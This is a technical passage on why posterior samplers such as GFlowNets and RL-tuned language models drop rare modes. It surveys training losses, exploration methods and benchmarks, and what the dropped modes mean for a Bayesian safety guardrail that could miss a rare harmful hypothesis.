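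Forward KL is hard to minimize directly because it averages over posterior draws, which are what the sampler is being trained to produce. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to reason in more varied ways, calls sampling from the target intractable. Simulation partly solves this problem. A developer draws a hypothesis from the prior and simulates a data set from it, which makes the hypothesis an exact posterior draw for that data set. Training on many such pairs minimizes forward KL averaged over simulated data. However, a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,024 appears in only about one pair in a thousand, and the real data may not resemble anything the simulator produces.

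The number of posterior draws used for training also matters. In *ScoreNF*, Kanaujia and Arora (2025) trained samplers on a mixture of four bell curves, for which they could generate exact draws, and then used each sampler to propose points for a correction step that accepts or rejects them. The acceptance rate for the forward-KL sampler's proposals was 85 percent with 10,000 training draws but 35 percent with 250.

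The standard substitute for posterior draws is importance weighting, which samples hypotheses from another distribution, often q, and weights each draw by its posterior probability divided by its probability under that distribution. If the draws come from q and q gives K a probability of one in a million, K's weight is 10,000. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a batch of 1,000 draws has only a 0.1 percent chance of containing K. Batches without K carry no information about it, and in a batch that contains K once, K has 91 percent of the total weight.

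*GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (2022) compares training objectives on several tasks. On a 128 × 128 grid with a rewarded region near each corner, forward KL found all four regions faster than other objectives but never modelled them precisely. In a molecule-design task, no setting tried for importance-weighted forward KL gave an average correlation above 0.1 between the sampler's log-probabilities and the log rewards, where a perfect sampler scores 1. On causal graphs with five variables, the sampler trained with importance-weighted reverse KL ended about twice as far from the exact posterior as the one trained without weighting.

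### Alpha-divergences

Alpha-divergences form a family that contains both kinds of KL. The parameter appears here as λ, since α already stands for the plausibility cutoff:

D(p‖q) = [1 − Σ p^λ × q^(1−λ)] ÷ [λ(1 − λ)]

As λ approaches 0 this becomes reverse KL, and as λ approaches 1 it becomes forward KL. Larger values of λ put more weight on places where q is too small. The last column of the table gives the upward pull on K's score when K has a probability of one in a million.

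| λ | K at zero | K at one in a million | 0.10 moved from A to B | Pull on K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reverse KL) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.0000092 |
| 0.5 (Hellinger) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.0002 |
| 1 (forward KL) | infinite | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.01 |
| 2 (half of chi-squared) | infinite | 50 | 0.033 | 50 |

At λ = 0.5, the loss of K still counts for less than the harmless shift from A to B. At λ = 2, it counts for about 1,500 times more than that shift, which is closer to what a guardrail needs. But these quantities have to be estimated from draws, and the weights scale roughly as (p/q)^λ, so a visit to K has a weight of 100 at λ = 0.5 and 100 million at λ = 2. If the draws come from q, K still appears once in a million draws whatever λ is, so a higher λ only makes each appearance change the estimate more.

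### Trajectory balance

Since a GFlowNet can build the same hypothesis in many orders, the widely used trajectory balance loss checks one order at a time:

L(τ) = ( ln [ Z × P_F(τ) ÷ ( R(x) × P_B(τ | x) ) ] )²

- τ is a trajectory, meaning one sequence of building steps that ends in the finished hypothesis x.
- P_F(τ) is the probability that the network takes those steps, found by multiplying its probabilities for each step.
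- R(x) is the reward, here prior times likelihood.
- P_B(τ | x) is the share of the reward that belongs to this particular order. For a causal graph with five arrows, it is 1/120 if all orders count equally.
- Z, the normalizer, is a learned estimate of the sum of all rewards.

The logarithm inside the outer brackets is the residual. It is negative when the network gives the trajectory too little probability, relative to the current Z, and positive when it gives too much. If the residual is zero for every trajectory, summing over the trajectories that lead to x gives Z × q(x) = R(x), because the shares P_B sum to one, and the sampler therefore matches the posterior.

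Suppose that the network has dropped K, divides A's and B's probability correctly among their building orders, and has learned a Z that is 0.99 of the true value. A's reward is 0.90 times the true sum, and the network samples A with probability 0.90/0.99. The ratio in the loss is therefore

0.99 × (0.90/0.99) ÷ 0.90 = 1

and its logarithm is zero. The same holds for B. Every trajectory that leads to A or B has a loss of exactly zero, although the sampler is missing the hypothesis that decides the verdict. If K keeps a probability of one in a million, the losses for A and B are about 10⁻¹², which is zero for practical purposes. On a visit to K, the residual is ln(0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ 0.01), or −9.22, and its square is 85.

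Once the sampler has lost K, minimizing the average loss over its own draws is enough to bring Z to 0.99. The minimizing value is the true sum multiplied by e^(−KL(q‖p)). Z therefore leaves out K's mass, and nobody notices because nobody knows the true sum.

When a sampler gives K a probability of one in a million, the loss averaged over the sampler's own draws is 0.000085. For the sampler that moved 0.10 of probability from A to B, with the correct Z, the same average is 0.117. A developer watching the training curve would see about 1,400 times more loss for this harmless sampler than for the one that nearly omits K. If the loss were averaged over posterior draws instead, K would contribute 0.85.

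Learning the normalizer Z also undermines a guarantee from Krichel and colleagues, who prove that reverse KL is at most the square root of the average loss on the sampler's own draws when Z is known. With the true Z, the sampler without K has a residual of 0.01005 on every trajectory, and the bound equals the reverse KL. With Z at 0.99 of its true value, the average loss is zero, and applying the bound would wrongly imply that the sampler is perfect. *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with zero loss reproduces the reward of every object it can generate and assigns nothing to the rest.

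### The link to reverse KL

Whitammer and colleagues connected trajectory balance to reverse KL in 2022. Their first proposition concerns on-policy training, in which the network learns from its own draws, and says that

gradient of KL(P_F‖P_B) = ½ × average gradient of L(τ)

for the weights that control the building steps. P_B here stands for the target distribution over whole trajectories, R(x) × P_B(τ | x) divided by the true sum of rewards.

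The gradient of a squared residual is twice the residual times the gradient of ln P_F. Averaged over the network's own draws, this is twice the gradient of reverse KL, because the terms that differ average to zero. Z drops out for the same reason. On-policy trajectory balance therefore has the same fading pull described above.

Their experiments on causal graphs with three, four and five variables fit the theory. Measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric, on-policy trajectory balance ended 0.022, 0.123 and 0.277 from the exact posterior, and on-policy reverse KL ended 0.022, 0.125 and 0.306 from it. The equivalence between the two objectives holds only on-policy. Trajectory balance can also train on samples from other distributions without importance weights, which is its main advantage over ordinary variational training.

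Standard training protects K because it treats the draws as fixed when it computes the gradient. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) points out that the full gradient of the average loss has a second term, which lowers the average by steering the sampler away from trajectories with large errors. When the sampler gives K a probability of one in a million, the ordinary term raises K's score with a strength of 0.000018, while the second term lowers it with a strength of 0.000085. A developer who differentiated the whole expression would therefore make K even rarer. The second term outweighs the ordinary one whenever K has less than about 14 percent of its correct probability.

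The proposed method keeps the second term only for trajectories with too little probability, and reverses its sign. This makes the upward pull on K 5.6 times stronger than in standard training. The restriction is essential because reversing the sign everywhere would also reward the sampler for visiting hypotheses to which it already assigns too much probability. The method provably reaches the correct distribution in simplified models. However, the pull is still proportional to q(K), so it is only 0.0001 when q(K) is one in a million.

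### Other losses for GFlowNets

Squaring the residual is a convention. *Beyond Squared Error* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the square with other functions and proves that each choice corresponds to a different divergence when training is on-policy. The paper sorts these divergences by whether they are zero-forcing or zero-avoiding. Under a zero-forcing objective, such as reverse KL, the best available sampler assigns zero probability wherever the target does. Under a zero-avoiding objective, such as forward KL, it assigns nonzero probability wherever the target does.

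They tested four losses. In the formulas, t is the residual with its sign reversed, so for K it is 9.22.

| Loss | Formula | Corresponds to | Loss on one visit to K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | t²/2 | Reverse KL | 42.5 |
| Linex(1/2) | 4e^(t/2) − 2t − 4 | Hellinger distance | 380 |
| Linex(1) | e^t − t − 1 | Forward KL | about 10,000 |
| Shifted-Cosh | e^t + e^(−t) − 2 | A divergence with both properties | about 10,000 |

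Linex(1) restores the full forward-KL pull of 0.01 on K's score without any posterior draws, because it weights each visit to K about 1,100 times as heavily as the squared loss does. This helps only if the sampler draws K, and with any of these losses, a run of 100,000 on-policy draws misses K 90 percent of the time.

In their most informative experiment, Hu and colleagues trained GFlowNets to generate 120-bit strings, 60 of which were targets with the same maximum reward. With trajectory balance and the squared loss, only one run in five came near all 60 targets within 250,000 steps. The Linex(1) and Linex(1/2) losses did so in all 15 of their runs, across three ways of setting up the balance condition. The Shifted-Cosh loss succeeded in all five runs in one set-up and in none in another.

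The zero-avoiding loss, Linex(1), made the sampler's probabilities less accurate. With trajectory balance, their rank correlation with the rewards was 0.74 for Linex(1) and 0.81 for the squared loss, although Hu and colleagues left out the runs in which the squared loss had collapsed. For a guardrail that looks for the worst plausible hypothesis, somewhat less accurate probabilities seem acceptable if the sampler finds more hypotheses. The inaccuracy matters more for a guardrail that averages over hypotheses.

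These results are weaker evidence about K than they appear. A target counted as found once the sampler had generated a string within 30 bits of it, even if the sampler later gave that target far too little probability. More importantly, all 60 targets had the same reward, so finding them does not show that a method keeps a mode with 1 percent of the probability when another has 90 percent.

*f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) extends the correspondence to training on draws from any source. Its losses have the gradients of the chosen divergence on-policy, and they keep the correct minimum off-policy as long as the training draws can reach everything to which the target assigns probability. The paper's alpha equals 1 − λ. On a grid with four modes, samplers trained with losses based on forward KL and Hellinger distance found all four sooner than one trained with trajectory balance,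 while a sampler trained with a more mode-seeking loss stayed at the first mode it found.

On the harder task of generating drug-like molecules, Fawkes and Hartford had to keep λ close to its value for ordinary trajectory balance for training to be stable. A λ of 0.25 gave more varied molecules than trajectory balance, while a λ of −0.2 led to mode collapse. If forward KL itself is too unstable on such tasks, the strong pull shown in the table above may be unavailable where a guardrail would need it most.

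Developers can try these losses with little effort. The documentation for *gfn.gflownet.losses* in torchgfn, a GFlowNet library, lists the alternatives from Hu and colleagues. It describes squaring as the standard approach, so a developer who follows the standard gets reverse KL.

### When the network cannot represent both

So far the network could match the posterior exactly. Now suppose that K consists of two statements, neither of which is in A or B, and that the data rule out either statement without the other. Suppose also that the sampler decides on each statement independently. If it includes either one only some of the time, it will sometimes produce one without the other. That outcome has zero posterior probability, so reverse KL becomes infinite. The best sampler under reverse KL therefore never includes either statement and so never produces K. Its reverse KL is 0.01005 nats, which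 more training cannot reduce.

Forward KL does better here, but it still gives K too little probability. Its best solution includes each statement in 1 percent of draws, so both appear together in one draw in 10,000, a hundredth of K's correct probability. About 2 percent of the draws are hypotheses that the data have ruled out. Unless those happen to predict harm, the averaging guardrail still approves the software.

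*Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) proves a general version of the reverse-KL result for samplers that treat all coordinates as independent. If the target has two components that are fully separated along two coordinates, the best such sampler covers only one of them. Its reverse KL to the target is its reverse KL to that component plus −ln(w), where w is the component's weight. This added term is about 0.01 for a component with weight 0.99 and 4.6 for one with weight 0.01, so the sampler will normally keep the larger component.

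When the sampler can represent each component perfectly by itself, training to the optimum keeps only the larger component and drops the smaller one entirely, whether the smaller one has 1 percent of the probability or 49 percent. Sheng and colleagues also show that collapse is nearly complete when the components are nearly separated. Their result describes the optimum, so it applies to any algorithm that reaches that optimum. As a remedy, they let the sampler rotate its coordinates, which can align two components along one axis, but they leave targets with more components to future work.

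GFlowNets and language models avoid this problem because they choose each step based on the earlier ones, so they can learn to include both statements or neither. Limited capacity may still affect them in less clear-cut ways, since they use the same weights for an enormous number of hypotheses.

### Collapse without a capacity limit

Mittal and colleagues note that reverse-KL training often covers only a handful of modes, even when the approximating family could represent more. Kanaujia and Arora saw this with normalizing flows, networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one. Trained with reverse KL, their flows missed one of four modes in one test and up to five of eight in another. On the eight-mode target, the collapsed flows had the highest acceptance rate of the four methods, at 93 percent, and the best effective sample size. Effective sample size is a common diagnostic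 that relies on the sampler's own draws.

If K has its own score, training always pushes that score up, though only weakly, so K would eventually return. A sampler that covers modes by moving bell curves around can get stuck, because a curve has to cross a region of low probability to reach a mode it has missed. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) analyses a linear model trained with reverse KL and finds that collapse is an attractor, a state that training moves towards and then stays in. A model trained with flow matching, which learns from samples of the target, can also miss modes for a long time, but only because it learns them slowly.

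*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) fits a sampler made of two bell curves to a target made of two bell curves, so the sampler has exactly the capacity it needs. The remedy, annealing, starts with a flattened target, made by raising every probability to a power below 1, and gradually restores the original. With a power of 0.5, K's share rises from 1 percent to 7.4 percent. K is then easier to find and omitting it incurs a larger penalty, but the sampler can still lose K as the target sharpens again.

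### Language models as posterior samplers

A language model that writes hypotheses as text can also serve as a posterior sampler. The usual way to adapt it is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model π to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the original model and β controls how closely π stays to it. The best possible π is proportional to π_ref × e^(reward/β). If the reward is the log-likelihood of the data and β is 1, this is prior times likelihood, with the original model as the prior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* set out this interpretation for language models of the GPT-3 generation. Fawkes and Hartford derive the consequence that matters here: apart from a constant, the objective is −β times the reverse KL between π and that posterior. Losing K therefore costs 0.01005 × β.

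The formula compares π with the prior, whereas the objective as a whole compares it with the posterior. This distinction helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that a model's outputs keep losing variety without the KL term, and that including the term preserves some of the original variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the reward term and argues that the KL term only opposes it. Both findings apply to the plant. With β at 0, the model does best by always writing A, which has the highest likelihood if the priors are equal. With β at 1, the target gives K its 1 percent, but training does little to restore K once it is gone.

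Values of β well below 1 remove K from the target itself. If the three hypotheses have equal priors and β is 0.1, the likelihoods are raised to the tenth power, and K's odds against A fall from 1 in 90 to about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁹. A perfectly trained model would then practically never mention K. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings, including a small β, tend to produce such concentrated targets. Replacing the reverse KL term with a forward one doesn't necessarily help, because the choice of term changes both the target and how the model approaches it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose redefining the target so that it has several modes. This suits a chatbot that should give varied answers, but a guardrail needs the posterior's own proportions, so its developers would have to undo the change.

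The sampler also inherits the original model's weaknesses. *SAGE* (2026) stresses that the reference distribution enters the target as a multiplier, so this training amplifies the original model's common outputs and suppresses its rare ones. If the original model almost never describes shared components in dosing systems, K's probability in the target is tiny even if K explains the data well. Better optimization would not fix this, because the bad prior is part of the target, and even a sampler that matched the target perfectly would rarely produce K.

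According to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, FlowRL trains language models to match a target distribution but still minimizes reverse KL and remains prone to mode-seeking. The paper's method instead approximates forward KL within a group of sampled answers. If the group comes from the model itself, training can raise K's probability only if the model has sampled K at least once.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts. This minimizes forward KL, but towards the distribution of the examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how this can pull probability away from something the model had already learned, while reverse KL can leave it intact. Fine-tuning a sampler only on a list of newly found disaster hypotheses could therefore erase K if K is not on the list.

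## Choosing where training samples come from

A sampler can lose K because training hardly ever visits it, so the source of the training samples is a second cause of mode dropping. It is also the main place a developer can intervene, because trajectory balance doesn't require the sampler to train on samples it drew itself.

### The visitation loop

In *Boosted GFlowNets*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues divide building sequences into those that end at easy-to-reach modes and those that end at hard-to-reach ones. If the training draws come from a distribution Q, then

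average loss = Q(easy) × loss on easy + Q(hard) × loss on hard

Training fits the easy modes first because it has many draws from them. The first term then goes to zero, and the remaining training signal is multiplied by Q(hard). As the sampler learns that the easy modes have high reward, it draws them more often, and Q(hard) falls further. The hard modes then get fewer corrections, stay underweighted and are drawn even less. This can happen even if the sampler initially gives every hypothesis nonzero probability.

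Malek and colleagues demonstrate the loop on a chain of 100 states. The sampler begins at the first state, and at each state it either stops or moves on to the next. Stopping at either end of the chain has a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere else has a reward of 1. If stopping and moving on start out equally likely, the initial chance of reaching the far end is below one in 10²⁹. The sampler finds the reward at the first state immediately. While training has covered only the first ten states, the best fit stops at the first state 92 percent of the time, when the correct figure is 34 percent. On-policy training first reached the far end after about 190,000 trajectories and had not converged after 200,000.

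It probably got there at all because the states in between have small rewards, and fitting them moves the sampler gradually along the chain. Training may reach K the same way if partial versions of K explain the data fairly well, but this path doesn't exist if the data rule out each of K's two statements without the other.

With more computing power, the sampler finds a rare hypothesis sooner, but the feedback loop remains because a larger batch only takes more draws from the same distribution. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that the expected number of draws before first reaching a hypothesis grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps needed to build it. Drawing complete hypotheses uniformly would avoid the sampler's bias, but the set is exponentially large and can't be listed, and many random combinations of parts are not valid hypotheses.

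### Random noise

The simplest remedy is to make some of the building choices at random. Suppose that a hypothesis takes 20 yes-or-no choices and that one training trajectory in ten is completely random. There are 2²⁰ possible hypotheses, about a million, so the random choices produce any given one about once in 10 million training trajectories. A sampler that gives K a probability of one in a million already draws it about ten times as often. The random choices only set a minimum rate at which training samples K, and with 40 choices per hypothesis that minimum falls to about once in 11 trillion trajectories.

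In the more common version, which *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (2023) describes, each step is random with a small probability. This mostly produces samples similar to those the sampler already builds. Suppose the sampler nearly always builds A and each step has a 10 percent chance of being random. If K differs from A in three of the 20 choices, a trajectory ends at K about once in 19,000 tries. If K differs in ten choices, that falls to about once in 17 trillion.

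A developer can also flatten the sampler's probabilities, but this helps less when there are many implausible hypotheses, as there are in a real hypothesis space. If A, B and K are the only hypotheses, raising each probability to the power 0.5 and rescaling increases K's from one in a million to about one in 1,250. With a million more hypotheses that each start at one in a billion, K's flattened probability is only one in 33,000, because the added hypotheses take up 96 percent of the draws. Training an exploratory sampler on a tempered reward, meaning the product of prior and likelihood, all raised to a power below 1, has the same weakness.

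Experiments with noise give mixed results. Dall'Antonia and colleagues trained single GFlowNets on a 31 × 31 grid with several reward patterns. With eight clusters, 30 percent noise reduced the average error from 0.0018 to 0.0010, but with two concentric rings, 50 percent noise reduced it only from 0.0017 to 0.0016.

In a search for antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, a GFlowNet without noise found 33 distinct promising sequences. With 10 percent noise it found about 70,000 on average, though results varied enormously between runs. Noise can work well in this search because tens of thousands of sequences count as a success and a random change to one often produces another, whereas finding K requires sampling one particular hypothesis.

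### Replay buffers and local search

A replay buffer stores hypotheses that earlier versions of the sampler drew, so that training can reuse them. The buffer holds finished hypotheses, and training uses the backward probabilities P_B to sample a sequence of building steps that leads to each one. Replay helps against forgetting, because if the sampler drew K early in training and then stopped drawing it, training can keep correcting the network on K from the copy in the buffer. It doesn't help if the sampler never drew K, because the buffer doesn't contain it.

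*Discrete Diffusion Samplers and Bridges* (Carter, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds two refinements. The first replays each hypothesis in proportion to its importance weight when it entered the buffer, which favours hypotheses that the sampler underweights. The second runs several steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo from stored hypotheses, then trains on the results. The target distribution guides this local search, instead of the network's learned probabilities.

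They tested both refinements on diffusion samplers, which here start from a fully masked string and fill in its positions over several steps. One target was a mixture of 40 bell curves, encoded as 32-bit strings. Only trajectory balance with both the weighted buffer and MCMC found all 40 modes. The Sinkhorn distance, which measures how far the samples would have to move to match true ones, was 2,142 for on-policy training, 114 with the buffer and 4.3 with the buffer and MCMC.

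The buffer alone was less reliable on a physics model with three equally likely ordered states. At low temperature, on-policy training had a distance of 162. Adding the buffer reduced it only to 156, while adding both the buffer and MCMC reduced it to 12. The loss function also matters. On the 40 bell curves, training with a related loss that estimates the normalizer from each batch ended at 1,070 even with both refinements.

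These results depend partly on which moves the MCMC could make. For the physics model, Carter and colleagues used a tailored algorithm that changes whole clusters of positions at once. For the bell curves, each move changed one bit, but in the encoding they chose, flipping one bit can move a point across the whole range.

A search for K would need similarly convenient moves. From A, a standard MCMC chain accepts a direct proposal of K about once in 90 tries, because K's posterior probability is about 1/90 of A's. If the chain must first pass through a hypothesis a million times less probable than A, it accepts that step about once in a million tries. MCMC takes little compute in these experiments because it only evaluates the target and doesn't run the network. For a guardrail, each evaluation means testing a hypothesis against all the data, which may take a lot of compute.

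In continuous problems, the slope of the target's log-density can also guide the sampler. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) notes that diffusion samplers often need this slope built into the network to avoid severe mode collapse. Distributions over computer programs or lists of statements have no such slope. Preliminary samples that show where the modes are also help, but relying on them for K assumes that the search for K has already succeeded.

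### Following uncertainty and loss

Thompson sampling was an early attempt to aim exploration at what a GFlowNet has not yet learned. The method, published for GFlowNets in 2023, gives one network several output layers and trains each on a different random selection of the trajectories. A randomly chosen layer builds each new trajectory. The layers tend to agree where training has been plentiful and differ elsewhere, so less familiar regions get more visits. On 120-bit strings, this found 60 percent more modes than on-policy training, flattening or noise, and took about 15 percent more computing time. However, the layers share the rest of the network, and they may all give a low probability to the steps that build K even if no training trajectory has reached K.

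Later methods train a second sampler to choose the training draws. In sibling-augmented GFlowNets, the second sampler follows a mixture of reward and novelty, where novelty is the error of another small network that becomes accurate on familiar states. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024) instead trains a "teacher" to draw hypotheses on which the main sampler has a high loss. The loss-guided method by Malek and colleagues is a simpler version. Leaving out some constants, the second sampler's rewards are

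teacher: loss × R^b

loss-guided: R + λ × loss

where R is the ordinary reward and the developer sets b and λ. The teacher also gives extra weight to hypotheses that the main sampler draws too rarely.

The difference between multiplying and adding could matter for a guardrail. Suppose the network gives a probability of one in a million to an implausible hypothesis whose posterior is 10⁻¹². The squared log error is about 190, more than twice K's 85, so the loss-guided method gives this hypothesis more weight than K, and there may be millions like it. The teacher multiplies the implausible hypothesis's loss by its tiny reward, and so gives more weight to K.

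Malek and colleagues found no disadvantage to adding. On three grid sizes, their method's error was slightly lower than the teacher's, but the differences were within the variation between runs. They also report that the teacher was numerically unstable when its settings differed from the recommended ones.

They claim that on one task, generating balanced sequences of parentheses encoded as zeros and ones, the loss-guided method found over 40 times more valid modes and reduced an exploration error by about 99 percent. For each method, they sampled 16,000 sequences and counted the distinct valid ones.

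| Sequence length | On-policy | Sibling-augmented | Loss-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23 | 473 | 1,425 |
| 24 | 15,309 | 7,387 | 7,770 |
| 32 | 23 | 4,392 | 7,805 |
| 40 | 89 | 102 | 7,746 |
| 48 | 54 | 35 | 7,553 |

At length 16, the loss-guided sampler found nearly all of the 1,430 valid sequences, 62 times as many as on-policy training. The ratio is even higher at the three longest lengths. At length 24, however, on-policy training found about twice as many as the loss-guided sampler, although both had the same exploration error of 0.01. This may be because the loss-guided counts come from only 8,000 draws, which would be consistent with all of its counts from length 24 up. On-policy training also succeeded at length 24 but collapsed at 16, which is odd because the shorter task should be easier. Its failures may depend on details of the setup as much as on difficulty.

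The test closest to a guardrail's problem was less encouraging. Malek and colleagues generated data from a known causal graph with between 5 and 13 variables and trained samplers to approximate the posterior over graphs. They scored how well the sampled graphs separated real arrows from absent ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For 13 variables, on-policy training scored 0.56, the sibling-augmented method 0.55 and the loss-guided method 0.57. These scores also compare the samples with the single graph that generated the data, so a sampler could score higher by dropping a plausible alternative graph, even though it would match the posterior less well.

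### Training on what is left over

Boosting trains samplers one after another, each on the reward that the earlier ones have not captured. Once the first sampler is trained, its weights are frozen. The reward that it implies for a hypothesis x is

R̂(x) = average of Z × P_F(τ) ÷ P_B(τ | x)

over building sequences τ that lead to x. The second sampler then trains on R(x) − R̂(x). To draw from the combination, one picks a sampler in proportion to its normalizer Z and runs it.

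Suppose the first sampler fits A and B and gives K a probability of one in a million. Almost none of A's and B's reward is left, so K makes up nearly all of the second sampler's target. If training succeeds, the first sampler has a normalizer of 0.99, the second has 0.01, and the mixture gives K its correct probability. The second sampler also starts from scratch, with no reward to draw it back to A. With 20 yes-or-no choices and a uniform starting distribution, it would visit K about once in a million draws, which is feasible. With 40 choices, it would need about a trillion draws to visit K once.

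The method works less well if the first sampler is also inaccurate on hypotheses other than K. If it captures only nine tenths of A's reward, the remainder is 0.09 for A and 0.01 for K. The second sampler then works mainly on the error for A, which hardly affects the guardrail.

On the grid tasks, Dall'Antonia and colleagues trained a single GFlowNet and each boosted version for 10,000 epochs in total. Without noise, boosting with two samplers lowered the average error from 0.0017 to 0.00026 on the rings and from 0.0010 to 0.00019 on a pattern of two crescents. The error fell less on the eight clusters, from 0.0018 to 0.0013 with three samplers. Adding a third sampler where two were enough usually did little harm.

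For the peptides, the result depended on how the loss combined the samplers. At 30 percent noise, subtracting the captured reward from the target gave about 60,000 distinct promising peptides, compared with 5,000 for a single GFlowNet. Adding the frozen sampler's reward to the new one's and fitting the sum to the full target gave only 163. Both versions have the same ideal solution, but subtraction pushes harder toward regions with too little probability. Each added sampler increases the compute needed for training, because calculating R̂ usually requires backward draws from all the earlier ones.

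Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, train a main sampler and a second sampler at the same time. The second aims to draw only hypotheses for which the main sampler captures less than a set fraction of the reward, with probability proportional to their reward, which may be tempered. The fraction is one fifth in several experiments. Dall'Antonia and colleagues criticize teachers and novelty bonuses for following the errors of neural networks, which are not on the same scale as the reward and can lead back to regions the main sampler already fits.

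In the plant example, the main sampler captures about one ten-thousandth of K's reward, so K qualifies while A and B do not. Draws from the second sampler make up 1 percent of the main sampler's loss, because the two normalizers determine the weights. If all those draws are K, the upward pull on K's score is about 0.18, about 10,000 times stronger than in on-policy training. The second sampler stops targeting K once the main sampler gives it one fifth of its correct probability, or 0.002. That happens to be just enough for the averaging guardrail to block the software.

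Younis and colleagues extend the division of labour to as many as 64 samplers. A classifier, trained to predict which sampler drew each hypothesis, splits that hypothesis's reward among the samplers, and each sampler trains on its own share. In one version, samplers also send trajectories that fall in another sampler's region to that sampler. The shares always add up to the full reward, so a perfectly trained mixture matches the target. Each sampler will miss some modes, but splitting the reward is meant to keep them from all missing the same ones. Starting samplers from different random weights doesn't ensure this, because they can still settle on the same modes.

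The total number of training trajectories was fixed, so each of the 64 samplers got far fewer than each sampler in a pair would. On a plant-breeding task with 1,024 optimal genotypes, the version with exchange found 39 percent of them, compared with 31 percent for independent samplers and 20 percent for samplers that shared one set of weights.

Adding samplers did not help any method when there were only a few isolated modes, the case most like K. Only an evolutionary method, which adds large random changes to whole networks, found all of these modes with up to eight networks. A network changed this way is nearly useless as a sampler, since 1,024 draws from it cover only two distinct outcomes, but the random changes may be how the method reached the isolated modes.

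### Before the first visit

Most of these methods would concentrate on K after finding it. The table shows the share of draws from each source that would be K, assuming that only A, B and K have appreciable rewards, that the main sampler gives K a probability of one in a million, and that any second sampler has learned its own target perfectly.

| Source of training draws | Share that are K |
|---|---|
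| Main sampler | 0.000001 |
| Main sampler with one trajectory in ten random | 0.000001 |
| Sampler trained on the reward to the power 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Loss-guided sampler, with K's loss scaled to equal A's reward | 0.48 |
| Importance-weighted buffer of 1,000 draws, one of them K | 0.91 |
| Teacher, booster, or explorer from *Avoid What You Know* | almost 1 |

The assumption about the second sampler is strong, because that sampler also learns only from hypotheses that training visits, and K's loss or leftover reward is unknown until something draws K. Until then, each method depends on indirect guidance. The teacher and the loss-guided sampler can reach K if similar hypotheses also have high losses. Tempered rewards and MCMC can reach it if the hypotheses in between are not too improbable. Boosting and the explorer shift sampling away from A and B, which at least avoids wasting draws there.

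*Avoid What You Know* proves this last effect. If both samplers have collapsed onto the same set of hypotheses and fit it perfectly, the average update moves the second sampler's probability out of that set. But the update favours everything outside the set equally, so if K is there along with a million implausible hypotheses, the update doesn't favour K over them.

Someone who already suspects K can write it down and add it to the replay buffer without searching for it. A search can also target hypotheses that predict harm, which none of the exploration methods above does.

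### Modes in benchmarks

The usual benchmarks mostly count high-reward objects, so success on them is weak evidence that a sampler covers a mode with 1 percent of the probability. In the peptide task from *Boosted GFlowNets*, every sequence with a predicted activity of at least 0.94 has the same reward. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (Chen, Drapeau and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the balance between forward and backward policies in the training objective and reports up to ten times as many modes on sets, bit strings and molecules. A method can achieve such a gain by finding many more high-reward objects while still missing an isolated one with a hundredth of the reward.

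Comparing whole distributions is closer to what a guardrail needs, but it can still fail to reveal that a sampler has lost K. In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues test their method of strengthening the pull on underweighted trajectories. On the two-ring target, the method's estimated total variation distance was 0.110, compared with 0.639 for ordinary trajectory balance. This distance equals the missing mass M, so the improvement is large, but a sampler with an M of 0.110 could still be missing eleven hypotheses as probable as K.

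The same study compared several methods on peptides by counting the distinct promising sequences each one found. Each method got the same number of network updates, including updates to any second sampler.

| Method | Distinct promising peptides |
|---|---|
| Stronger pull on underweighted trajectories | 11,637 |
| Explorer from *Avoid What You Know* | 2,674 |
| Linex(1) loss | 953 |
| Adaptive teacher | 218 |
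| Ordinary trajectory balance | 111 |
| Sibling-augmented | 81 |

These are averages over only four runs, and in one of them the explorer beat the top method. Rankings also change from task to task. The sibling-augmented method ranks last here, below ordinary training, but it had far lower errors than ordinary training on most of Malek and colleagues' grids. New methods also tend to come out ahead in the papers that introduce them. A developer should therefore test exploration methods on their own hypothesis space, preferably with a low-probability mode planted far from the dominant one.

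The bell-curve test by Carter and colleagues comes closest to such a test. If the 40 curves have equal weights, each has 2.5 percent of the probability, not much more than K has. But because the weights are equal, no curve attracts the sampler the way A does.

### Filling in what training never visited

A network could generalize from other hypotheses and give K a reasonable probability without visiting it. Krichel and colleagues tested this on square grids with nine equally rewarded patches. They hid about three quarters of the cells at random and skipped every training trajectory that passed through a hidden cell. They then computed the network's exact distribution and compared it with the full reward.

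Networks trained with detailed balance, a loss computed separately for each building step, reconstructed the hidden parts slightly better than those trained with trajectory balance. A version that also used rewards for unfinished objects did best. Krichel and colleagues caution that such rewards are usually unavailable. Causal graphs may be an exception, because a graph with some arrows still missing is itself a hypothesis with a prior and a likelihood.

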